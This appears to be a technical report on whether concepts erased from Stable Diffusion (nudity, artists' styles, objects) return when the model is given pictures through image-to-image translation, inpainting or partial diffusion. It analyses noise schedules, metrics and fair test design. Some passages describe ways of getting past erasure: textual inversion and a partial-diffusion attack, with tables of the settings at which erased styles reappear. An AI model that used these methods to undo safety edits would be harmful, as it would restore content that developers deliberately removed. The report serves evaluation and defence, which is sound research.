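# Regenerating erased concepts from supplied images through image-to-image translation and inpainting

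## Concept erasure and the ways a model can start from a picture

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a garbage truck, a painter's style or a real person's likeness. Most research on it uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. The model learned from an enormous collection of captioned images scraped from the web, and it can imitate many things that artists, celebrities and its own makers don't want it to. Researchers erase a concept by altering the model's weights, then enter the concept's name as a prompt and check that the model generates something else. In this report, "original model" refers to the generator before this change and "erased model" to the generator after it.

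Stable Diffusion can take a partly noised or partly masked picture, as well as words, and complete it. In *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave erased models pictures of the concepts they were supposed to have lost, and those concepts appeared nearly intact in the outputs. Either the models could still draw the concepts or they kept what was already in the pictures, and most of the difficulty in this subject lies in telling which.

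Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) argued in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that editing a model's weights removes a concept permanently, even for users who have the model itself. Those users can also supply pictures, so it matters whether a picture can bring the concept back. The paper compared erasure with two older safeguards. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter, which any user could switch off because the code was public. Version 2.0 was retrained on cleaned data, which took 150,000 GPU hours and only partly worked. Across 4,703 benchmark prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 of its images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

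### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that keeps what the eye would notice. The model adds and removes noise only on the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

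The noising process is older than Stable Diffusion and takes the form that *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) popularized. It adds a little random noise at each of many steps, and because the noise is Gaussian one can jump to any step at once:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $t$ is the step. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as $t$ grows, so $z_t$ goes from nearly all picture to nearly all noise. The first term doesn't quite vanish before the very end, so a latent that looks like static can still hold a faint version of the picture.

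The denoiser network predicts $\epsilon$ from $z_t$. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of this prediction on noised latents of real images. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the denoiser predicts, and repeats, often about 50 times. The denoiser has no record of where a noisy latent came from, so a latent halfway through an ordinary run and a photograph's latent with the right amount of noise added are the same kind of input.

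A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors called embeddings, and cross-attention layers connect these to the picture. Each location in the noisy picture produces a query, each word produces a key and a value, and the match between query and key determines how much of that word's value the location receives. In Rombach and colleagues' design, the queries come only from the picture, and the keys and values come only from the text. The denoiser also has self-attention layers, in which parts of the picture attend to one another, and convolutions, which work on small neighborhoods. Neither takes the text as a direct input.

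One more device strengthens the grip of the prompt. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trains a single network both with a condition and without one, putting a null token where the condition would go. In Stable Diffusion the null token is the encoding of an empty string, as *DiG-IN* (2023) explains. At every step the sampler asks for two predictions, one for the prompt $c$ and one for the empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

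$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

If the user's prompt is empty, the bracketed term is zero, and only the noisy latent guides the denoiser. This makes the empty prompt a useful probe, because whatever the output shows came from the latent or from the weights.

### What the erasure methods change

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort concept erasure methods into those that fine-tune the weights, those that compute new weights directly, and those that intervene while the model runs without changing its weights. Experiments with supplied pictures mainly test the first two groups, and the same few methods appear repeatedly.

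**ESD** (Erased Stable Diffusion) is the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. It trains a copy of the denoiser, with weights $\theta$, against the frozen original, with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

The bracketed term is the one from guidance, with its sign reversed and multiplied by a strength $\eta$. Given the words "Van Gogh", the copy learns to predict what the original would predict if it were steered away from Van Gogh. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the others. ESD-x suits painting styles, because ESD-u also removed traits of Van Gogh's style from other artists' work.

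**UCE** (Unified Concept Editing), introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), needs no training. It solves a least-squares problem for new key and value matrices, so that an artist's name produces the keys and values that "art" used to produce, while those for a list of other concepts stay the same. The edit takes under a minute and handled about 100 artists at once before image quality declined.

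**MACE** (Mass Concept Erasure), from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), builds on the observation that the text encoder spreads a concept across the whole prompt. For example, the marker that ends a prompt about a puppy is enough to produce a puppy. MACE first recomputes the key and value matrices so that the neighboring words lose their traces of the concept. It then trains one small add-on per concept to suppress attention from the picture to the concept's name, and merges up to 100 add-ons into one model.

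In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduce **RECE**, which starts from the matrices UCE has edited. It calculates which embedding would make them respond as the original matrices did to the concept's name, erases that embedding too, and repeats. The process takes about three seconds.

**Task vectors** edit the weights as a whole. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model towards the concept, record how the weights changed, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights.

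**Gradient ascent** trains the denoiser to increase its usual loss on images of the concept, which makes it worse at predicting the noise in them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) uses it for comparison, with runs of 10 to 60 steps because longer runs damage the whole model.

**STEREO** has two stages. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) first alternate between erasing the concept and searching for embeddings that bring it back. They then return to the original model and erase the concept once, steering the model away from all the embeddings the search found and using an "anchor" concept to preserve its other abilities.

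All of these methods work when the prompt names the concept. They differ under textual inversion, which leaves the weights alone and optimizes a new word embedding until the erased model reproduces example images of the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested every method above except MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using both prompts that name the concept and textual inversion. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased object. The last column gives the same measure for concepts that were not erased, where higher is better.

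| Method | Concept named in the prompt | After textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The erasure methods that resist attempts to recover a concept also damage other concepts. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a competing method, likewise finds that STEREO is robust but reduces image quality. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues explain the difference between methods with two mechanisms. Guidance-based avoidance directs the model away from the concept when prompted for it, but the model may still be able to generate it. Destruction-based removal makes the concept itself unlikely under the model and also damages related concepts. They treat these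 as tendencies, and several methods fit one mechanism in some tests and the other in different tests.

Textual inversion is not a pure test of memory either, because an embedding fitted to a hundred images can carry information about them into the model. Pham and colleagues suspect that for some models a long enough prompt will always bring back the unwanted output, so they measure how complex the successful input has to be. A supplied picture raises the same worry much more strongly, since it holds far more information than a word.

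### Why an edit to the words can miss the picture

UCE is the clearest case because it changes only the matrices that turn text into keys and values, and the picture never passes through those matrices. The picture reaches the denoiser through the queries, the self-attention and the convolutions, all of which UCE leaves unchanged. In the solution that Gong and colleagues give, with one erased term and no concepts to preserve, the edit shifts the output for any other embedding in proportion to that embedding's overlap with the erased term. If the erased term is "garbage truck", a prompt that has little in common with it is treated almost the same as before, whatever the noisy latent shows.

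The effect of naming an erased concept also depends on what the edit replaces it with. If UCE maps the concept to the empty prompt, naming it is roughly equivalent to giving no prompt, and the denoiser continues from what is already in the latent. ESD trains the denoiser to move away from the concept, so naming it should steer the output away from a supplied picture that shows it. Without the name in the prompt, there is no obvious trigger for that steering.

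There is some direct evidence that layers outside cross-attention can draw an object the prompt doesn't name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues generated two similar images of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it, and mapped each layer type's contribution. The cross-attention contribution depended on the word, while self-attention helped form the car in both cases. This is a single illustration from one block of the network, and it doesn't measure anything about erased models, but it was the reason for offering ESD-u.

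ESD-u changes the layers that handle the picture, so the argument about UCE does not apply to it directly. However, its training target specifies a new prediction only when the prompt is the concept's name, not when the prompt is empty. The training latents are a further weakness. ESD generates them with the copy being trained, using the concept's name as the prompt. As erasure takes hold, these partly denoised images should show less and less of the concept, so the copy gets little training on latents that plainly contain it, such as those made from a user's photograph of the concept.

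Pham and colleagues used textual inversion on an ESD model with Van Gogh erased and found that embeddings some distance from his name still produced images in his style. The erasure covered only inputs close to the phrase used in training. They then built a toy generator of handwritten digits and erased the zero in two ways. Fine-tuning the generator to produce other digits when asked for a zero left many other inputs that still produced zeros. Subtracting a task vector, learned without a prompt, reduced zeros across the input space. The experiment varied the prompt rather than supplying a picture, but it suggests that an edit made without reference to words is more likely to hold when the words are missing.

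Das and colleagues offer much the same explanation for their own results. They conjecture that the methods they tested (UCE, MACE and a task-vector method called Moderator) depend too much on the prompt and too little on the latent that contains the concept. They point out that even Moderator learns its task vector from images paired with text. They ran no experiment to separate this explanation from others. One obvious alternative is that the picture was never damaged enough for changes to the weights to affect the output.

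### Three ways of supplying a picture

Picture input used to be a specialist's tool but is now a standard service. Das and colleagues note that the companies behind text-to-image models also offer editing, in which a user uploads an image and describes the change. The same network can both generate and edit images, so a company that erased a concept for generation would naturally expect the erasure to hold for editing. It is uncertain how far results from Stable Diffusion carry over to current commercial editors. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that MACE depends on the denoising schedule of diffusion models and cannot be applied to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece in sequence. The word-side approach is still in use, however. *Empty SPACE* (2026) proposes another erasure method that edits the cross-attention matrices.

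Image-to-image translation adds noise to the supplied picture and has the model denoise it into a new one. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) developed it in *SDEdit* for tasks such as turning a rough painting of a few strokes into a realistic image. The noise hides the crude detail but leaves the broad layout, and the model fills in plausible new detail. How much of the picture survives depends on the denoising strength, a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how far along the noise schedule the picture goes before denoising starts. Das and colleagues used a more exact related method called inversion, which finds the particular noise that leads back to the picture.

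Inpainting masks one region of a picture and has the model fill it in to match the rest. Someone might mask the middle of a Van Gogh landscape to see whether a model with his style erased continues the swirling brushwork or paints a plain sky. The visible area gives the denoiser strong hints about color, texture and subject. It also stays in the final image, so the result can look like a Van Gogh because of what was supplied rather than what the model painted.

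The last way needs no outside picture. In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first denoising steps towards the concept, and the erased model runs the rest. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues switched models after 5 or 10 of 50 steps, when the latent is still largely noise but the original model has already moved it some way towards the concept. According to the MACE paper, the early steps of a portrait form a vague outline that could be almost anyone, and the identity settles later. An erased model that finishes the image correctly has therefore supplied a good part of the detail, though it started from a latent that its own weights might never have produced.

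### Recovery, copying and the measures

When the concept appears in the output, the cause may be recovery or copying. Recovery means that the erased model can still generate the concept. The concept can also be copied from the supplied picture, if the picture already showed it and enough of the picture survived.

A denoiser whose training data contained every kind of vehicle except garbage trucks would still return a garbage truck if given a lightly noised photograph of one, because it would only have to clean up the edges. Das and colleagues hold that a model which has truly erased a concept should never produce it under any circumstances. This denoiser fails that standard, although it never learned the concept. The standard makes sense for a company that must answer for every image its service returns, but it is a poor guide to what the weights contain. To test that, the noise or the mask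 has to remove whatever identifies the truck, so that the model must supply it.

Das and colleagues compare their erased models with the original model, as do Lu, Kriplani and colleagues. This shows how much of the concept appears when the model's knowledge is intact. A comparison with a model that never learned the concept would be more informative, because if an erased model scored higher than that model, the difference would have to come from the erased model's weights.

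One recurring measure in the experiments is the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images so that matching pairs get similar embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging captions, with the cosine multiplied by 2.5, according to *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025). Erasure papers use other scales. Das and colleagues report the plain cosine and count 0.25 or more as a sign that the concept is present, while Lu, Kriplani and colleagues report figures such as 30.2, evidently the cosine times 100.

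A threshold of 25 on that second scale is unreliable. When the prompt named the erased concept, images from the gradient-ascent models averaged 24.3, yet the classifier recognized the object in only 0.6 percent of them. STEREO's images averaged 19.6. An image only vaguely related to the concept can score in the mid-twenties, and differences between models are more informative than absolute scores.

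Classifier accuracy is the share of images for which a separate recognition network ranks the concept first. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues use a network trained on photographs of ordinary objects, including parachutes, churches and garbage trucks. For painting styles they use CLIP similarity to classify the images, so classifier accuracy is not independent of the CLIP score there. Das and colleagues add a classifier for famous faces, since they found that CLIP scores stayed high after an edit changed the face, probably because the clothes and setting were still there.

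LPIPS compares two images without using text. It runs both through an image-recognition network and adds up the differences between their activations over several layers, weighting some features more than others. A score of zero means no difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) showed that such features match human judgments of similarity much better than older formulas do. Das and colleagues pair LPIPS with a pixel-by-pixel error, which changes even when an image is rotated slightly.

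LPIPS between the supplied picture and the output is the most direct measure of copying. If a classifier finds a garbage truck and LPIPS is close to zero, the output is nearly identical to the input, so the result is little evidence about whether the weights retain the concept. A high LPIPS means the model has redrawn much of the image, which makes a truck in the output better evidence of recovery. It is still not conclusive, because the model may have redrawn the street and left the truck alone.

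## What denoising strength does to the supplied picture

Almost any denoiser will recover a garbage truck from a lightly noised picture of one, so a result at only one denoising strength is hard to interpret. The noise schedule gives a good idea of which strengths are informative.

### SDEdit and the choice of a start time

A user of SDEdit supplies a picture, typically a rough painting, and chooses a start time $t_0$ between 0 and 1. Meng and colleagues call this picture the guide. SDEdit adds the amount of Gaussian noise that the model's schedule sets for $t_0$ to the guide, then runs the ordinary denoising process from $t_0$ back to 0. This needs no extra training because the model has already learned to denoise images at every noise level. A start time of 0 returns the guide unchanged, and a start time of 1 amounts to generating a random image.

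More noise hides more of the crude painting, but it also hides more of what the user wanted to keep. Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off with a model trained on pictures of churches. They simulated stroke paintings to use as guides by heavily smoothing real photographs and reducing them to six colors. They ran SDEdit from start times of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, where a later start means more noise. They measured faithfulness by the squared pixel distance between guide and output, and realism by KID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better). Later start times gave more realistic but less faithful images, and they recommend values from 0.3 to 0.6 for reasonable guides. An all-white guide needs a later start because no realistic photograph is close to it.

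In a test of cruder and finer stroke paintings as guides, KID was 0.0233 with three colors and 0.0126 with fifty. The best competing method did worse on the same paintings, scoring 0.0379 and 0.0307. A three-color painting contains no windows or stonework, so the church model must have added them. This is a clear case of recovery in this report's terms, because the input set the layout and the model's weights supplied the church.

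Meng and colleagues also gave the church model a stroke painting of a horse to test whether the method tolerates odd inputs, and they reported that it generally does. They did not measure how much of the horse survived, although a model that has learned only churches is the comparison that research on erasure lacks.

For low noise they offer a mathematical bound. It applies to a version of the model that adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma(t_0)$ without shrinking the picture. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

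$$\|x_{\text{guide}} - x_{\text{out}}\|^2 \le \sigma^2(t_0)\left(C\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $C$ is a ceiling on the squared length of the model's score, the direction in which it moves a noisy image. The published proof drops some cross terms, so the constants are too small, but the dependence on the noise is right. As $\sigma(t_0)$ shrinks, the whole right-hand side goes to zero. Nothing in the bound except $C$ depends on what the model has learned. An erased model with the same $C$ as the original must therefore stay just as close to a lightly noised picture of a garbage truck.

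### The strength setting in Stable Diffusion

Most users encounter SDEdit through Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library, where the start time is called "strength". According to Hugging Face's *Image-to-image* documentation, strength defaults to 0.8 and determines how much noise is added and how many denoising steps are run. With 50 steps at the default strength, the model runs only the last 40.

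On a schedule of 1,000 steps, a strength of $s$ corresponds to step $t = 1000s$, apart from rounding. The noising formula in the previous section then gives the picture a weight of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and the noise a weight of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. To find $\bar\alpha_t$ for Stable Diffusion 1, start from the variance of the noise added at each step. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give it as

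$$\beta_t = \left(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i) + \sqrt{0.012}\;i\right)^2, \qquad i = \frac{t-1}{999}$$

and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta$ over all steps up to $t$. Multiplying this out gives the following weights. The last column is $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, the signal-to-noise ratio.

| Strength | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
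| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.015 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.0047 |

At a strength of 0.5, the noise already has more than twice the power of the picture, and at the default of 0.8, the picture's weight is 0.19. The strength is therefore not the fraction of the picture that the model replaces.

The same strength can also have different effects in different models. The church model uses a different schedule from Stable Diffusion, and start times of 0.3 and 0.6 leave the picture with weights of about 0.63 and 0.16. Stable Diffusion reaches those weights at strengths of roughly 0.42 and 0.84. This conversion is only approximate, because the church model adds noise to pixels and Stable Diffusion adds it to latents. If a paper reports a strength without naming the model and schedule, readers can't tell how much of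 the picture survived.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, a strength of 1 "essentially ignores image", which is nearly true. Lin and colleagues calculated that the picture keeps a weight of 0.068265 even at step 1,000, the last step. The remaining signal carries the coarsest information, such as the average of each channel. Stable Diffusion learns in training to rely on this information, so it tends to produce images of medium brightness when it starts from pure noise, whose average is always close to zero. Many samplers begin before the last step, where the picture's weight is slightly higher. A common 50-step setup begins at step 981, where the weight is about 0.076. Starting from fresh noise instead of setting the strength to 1 removes the picture's influence entirely.

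### Evidence from the picture and expectation from the model

There is a precise way to say how the picture and the model share the work. *Critical windows* (2024) treats noising an image and then denoising it as drawing a sample from the distribution of clean images given the noisy one. Bayes' rule splits that distribution into two factors:

$$p(z_0 \mid z_t) \;\propto\; p(z_t \mid z_0)\; p(z_0)$$

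The first factor measures how well a candidate clean image $z_0$ explains the noisy latent $z_t$. It depends on the supplied picture and the noise schedule, so it is the same for every model. The second factor, the prior, is the probability the model assigns to that image without the supplied picture, and it reflects what the model has learned about garbage trucks. A text prompt also changes the prior. An ideal erasure would give garbage trucks almost no weight in the prior. Copying occurs when the first factor determines the output, and recovery occurs when the concept appears because the prior still favors it.

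An example with a single number shows how the balance shifts. Suppose the prior for one value in the latent is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. After noising, the best estimate of the original value is

$$\hat z_0 = (1-w)\,m + w\,\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad w = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\, v}{\bar\alpha_t\, v + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}$$

The evidence gets weight $w$, and the model's expectation gets weight $1-w$. With a variance of 1, $w$ equals $\bar\alpha_t$. A larger variance makes the expectation weaker, so the picture gets more weight.

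| Strength | Evidence weight, variance 1 | Evidence weight, variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

If the sampler adds fresh randomness at each step, $w$ is also the correlation between the supplied value and the output value across many pictures. Deterministic samplers, which are common because they need few steps, preserve more of the supplied picture. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (Wang and Vastola, 2023) solves the deterministic process exactly for Gaussian data, and its solution implies a correlation of $\sqrt{w}$. At strength 0.75 and variance 1, the correlation is 0.24 with a deterministic sampler and 0.06 with one that adds randomness. Two laboratories using the same model, picture and strength could therefore see different amounts of copying if they chose different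 samplers.

### Why the layout survives and the detail doesn't

The column for variance 100 represents coarse structure. For example, a block of 10 by 10 latent cells, covering about 80 by 80 pixels of the image, may be all light or all dark together because the cells belong to the sky. Adding the hundred values and dividing by ten gives one number for the whole block. If each value has a variance of 1, this number has a variance of 100 because the values vary together. The noise is independent from cell to cell, so it largely cancels in the same sum and its variance stays at 1.

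Real images contain a great deal of low-frequency structure. Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, point out that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, while white noise has equal power at all frequencies. They noised an image on Stable Diffusion's schedule and kept only the one or three lowest frequencies of the result. The coarse pattern of light and color was still recoverable from step 500, and partly from step 1,000.

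In Wang and Vastola's solution, a feature's turning point comes where the noise variance equals the feature's scaled variance. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, a feature of variance 1 reaches that point at a strength of about 0.35, and a feature of variance 100 at about 0.93. Between those strengths, the model redraws the fine detail, which has low variance, and keeps the arrangement, which has high variance. Consistent with this, Wang and Vastola found that disturbing Stable Diffusion's process early tends to change the layout and content, while disturbing it late changes only details.

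A painting style includes both coarse and fine features. If someone supplies a Van Gogh landscape at strength 0.75, the broad areas of blue and yellow in the output come mostly from the supplied picture, and the individual brushstrokes come mostly from the model. If the model has had his style erased, swirling strokes in its output would therefore be some evidence of recovery, but the palette would be almost none. A CLIP score mixes the two, so a high score could partly reflect colors copied from the supplied picture.

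Small local features can survive noising that changes what an object is, so it is too simple to say that layout survives and detail doesn't. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) noised photographs of a thousand kinds of object to different steps and denoised them with a model that received no label. Using 10,000 images, they compared the originals with the outputs at each layer of an image-recognition network. Around the middle of the schedule, similarity in the final layer dropped sharply, which means that the object had turned into something else. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to small local features, changed gradually and after the drop was higher than in the other layers.

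Parts of the old object ended up in the new one. In one example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and in another, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues use such cases to dispute an earlier observation, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. The disagreement is partly about terms. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which extends this line of work, explains that "low-level" here can mean parts of objects, such as the eyes in a face, as well as fine texture. It also accepts that high frequencies disappear first. Using CLIP embeddings, it puts the change of object at about 0.6 to 0.7 of the schedule, somewhat later than the halfway point in the earlier paper.

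A classifier can miss some of what an erased model copies from the supplied picture. An output might keep the wheels and rear hopper of a supplied garbage truck while the classifier labels it a bus. At high strengths, the original model with an empty prompt will often turn the truck into something else, so if an erased model does the same, the erasure may not be the cause.

### When an erasure can make a difference

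The weights above describe single features, but recognizing an object depends on many features together. Suppose the clean image can only be the supplied street with a garbage truck or the same street with an ordinary truck, and the two latents differ by one unit in each of 400 of their 16,384 numbers. Half the squared distance between the latents is then 200. For a typical draw of the noise, the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the garbage truck is 200 times the signal-to-noise ratio.

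Suppose the two images are equally likely beforehand under the original model, but the odds of the garbage truck are one in a million under the erased model, a drastic erasure. The table shows how often an ideal denoiser would then return the garbage truck.

| Strength | Original model | Erased model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | nearly always | nearly always |
| 0.5 | nearly always | nearly always |
| 0.75 | nearly always | 14% |
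| 0.9 | 95% | almost never |
| 1.0 | 72% | almost never |

At strength 0.5, the erased model appears unchanged, even though erasure made garbage trucks a million times less likely under it. At 0.75, each value has an evidence weight of only 0.06, but 400 such values together multiply the odds by about 160,000. Strong copying is therefore possible even when the noisy picture looks like static.

The strength at which the changeover happens depends on the object. If the truck were larger and the two latents differed in 1,600 numbers, an ideal erased model would still reproduce it nearly every time at a strength of 0.75. No standard strength can therefore make the test equally hard for a garbage truck, a small logo and a painting style.

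Actual denoisers only approximate this ideal, and editing the weights need not act like changing the prior. UCE mostly changes the response to particular words, so with an empty prompt it may barely change the prior for garbage trucks. The erased model would then match the original at every strength. An edit could also make the denoiser damage any image that resembles the concept, even a lightly noised one. The calculation doesn't establish which of these happens, but it shows that they would produce different curves.

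### What a fair test needs

A test has to cover a range of strengths, since the informative part of the range isn't known in advance. At each one, three models should receive the same noisy pictures. The original model gives what is in practice an upper bound, which can fall well below 100 percent once the noise is heavy. A model that never learned the concept gives the lower bound, though general knowledge of similar things may help it. If $O(s)$, $N(s)$ and $E(s)$ are the shares of outputs showing the concept at strength $s$ for the original, never-trained and erased models, a simple measure of recovery is

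$$R(s) = \frac{E(s) - N(s)}{O(s) - N(s)}$$

Suppose that at strength 0.75 the garbage truck appears in 90 percent of the original model's outputs, 60 percent of the erased model's and 20 percent of the never-trained model's. Then $R$ is 40/70, or about 57 percent, so the erasure has removed about 43 percent of what the model's knowledge contributed. At strength 0.25 all three models might score 98 percent. $R$ would then be 0/0, which is undefined, and the test could not show whether the erased model's weights still hold the concept.

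A model never trained on garbage trucks would need the same design and the same training data minus every garbage truck, and retraining Stable Diffusion this way for each concept would cost far too much. With small models, one could feasibly train two generators on a few dozen kinds of object, one with garbage trucks and one without, then erase garbage trucks from the first and compare the two. For a large model, a cheaper test would be to supply pictures of an invented object, which it can't have learned, and see how faithfully it reproduces them. This is a weaker control because some shapes are easier to copy than others.

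An evaluation should also measure the distance between each output and its input, using a metric such as LPIPS. It is preferable to compute this distance only inside the object's outline, because redrawing the street can make the whole-image distance large even when the truck is unchanged. Distance rises with strength for any model, so it should be compared with the original model's distance at the same strength.

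Work on data unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training images instead of a whole concept, suggests further precautions. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) uses the same random seed and the same noise for every method it compares, so that a lucky draw can't favor one of them. The sampler and the prompt should stay fixed for the same reason. Image quality needs checking as well, because a model that degrades every image would pass a test that only checks whether the erased concept is gone. In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026), the method whose outputs least resembled the deleted images had an FID above 430. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones overall, and a score that high means the model no longer produces usable images.

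### How close the existing experiments come

No published study appears to have tested a range of denoising strengths on concept-erased models. The two main tests with supplied pictures use inversion instead of adding random noise. Das and colleagues invert each picture through the full noise schedule and reconstruct it with an empty prompt. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, also start from fully inverted latents. They note that SDEdit's random noise may overwrite details or alter objects, and that inversion arose to avoid this.

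SDEdit loses detail from the supplied picture, which is a drawback for editing but makes it useful as a test. An inverted latent can look like pure static and still encode the whole image, so the weights in the tables above don't apply to it. If a garbage truck comes back from an inverted latent, the model's knowledge of garbage trucks may have contributed very little. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues come closer to a sweep of denoising strengths by passing images from the original model to the erased one at two different points in the denoising process, but the original model generated those images, so they don't test pictures supplied from outside.

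The closest measurements come from data unlearning. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) takes a face from the training set, adds noise up to step 250 of 1,000, and denoises it with the model before and after unlearning. It compares each output to the original using SSCD, a similarity score designed to detect copied images. The successful unlearning methods reduced the score by more than half. On that model's noise schedule, the picture still has a weight of about 0.72 at step 250, so an ideal denoiser would have kept most of the face even if it assigned that face a very low probability.

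This is good evidence that a denoiser need not copy the supplied picture at low strength. Training can make it move away from a picture still plainly visible in its input, which is a stronger effect than lowering the prior. However, the target was one known photograph, while erasing the concept of garbage trucks has to work on photographs that nobody had when editing the model.

*ReTrack* (2025) uses the same test at a quarter of the schedule, where much of the training image's information is still in the noisy input. The similarity score alone therefore can't show how much of that information the model retains, although the paper describes it that way. The drop in the score after unlearning is more informative, because the input is the same before and after.

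*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) adds a second noise level, testing six faces at steps 250 and 500, where the picture's weights are about 0.72 and 0.28. It reports a normalized similarity alongside the raw score because the raw score can mislead. The paper proposes unlearning only at selected time steps or frequencies. At step 250 this left the raw similarity about the same and improved the normalized one, while at step 500 it improved both. A comparison using only raw similarity at step 250 would have missed the benefit, though two noise levels are still too few to draw a curve.

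## Finishing a picture that the original model began

A test of an erased model can start from an image partly generated by the original model instead of a photograph. The original model runs the first few denoising steps, and the erased model continues from the unfinished latent. After a tenth of the steps, the latent contains no finished garbage truck, so there is much less to copy. However, the original model can still generate garbage trucks, and its steps have already begun to form one.

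### The first version of the test

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure partial diffusion. The original model ran the first fraction ψ of the denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest, both with a guidance scale of 7.5 and the same prompt, which named the erased concept. Erasure normally works with such a prompt, and the test differed from an ordinary one only in the latent that the erased model started from.

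The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 100 steps, eight fractions from 0.001 to 0.55, and 200 images in each evaluation set. They tested ESD-x, ESD-u and three other methods. Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat the concept as something more general, such as treating the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat as any cat. Safe self-distillation (SDD) trains the model to make the same prediction for the concept's name as for no prompt. SafeGen edits self-attention layers, so it depends less on words.

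Sharma and colleagues present partial diffusion as an attack by someone who has the model's weights. The attack is odd because it needs the original model, which could draw the concept on its own. The test is more useful for finding out what the erased model can still do.

The table lists the fractions at which objects and styles reportedly came back. At a fraction of 0.25, the erased model runs the remaining three quarters of the steps, which corresponds to a denoising strength of about 0.75.

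| Prompt | Erasure method | Fraction run by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| *Starry Night* by Van Gogh | ESD-x | 0.25 |
| Dragon in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator | Ablating Concepts | 0.25 in one caption, 0.01 in another |
| R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot | Ablating Concepts | about 0.001 |
| *The Bedroom in Arles* by Van Gogh | SDD | about 0.05 |
| Portrait of Van Gogh | SDD | about 0.55 |

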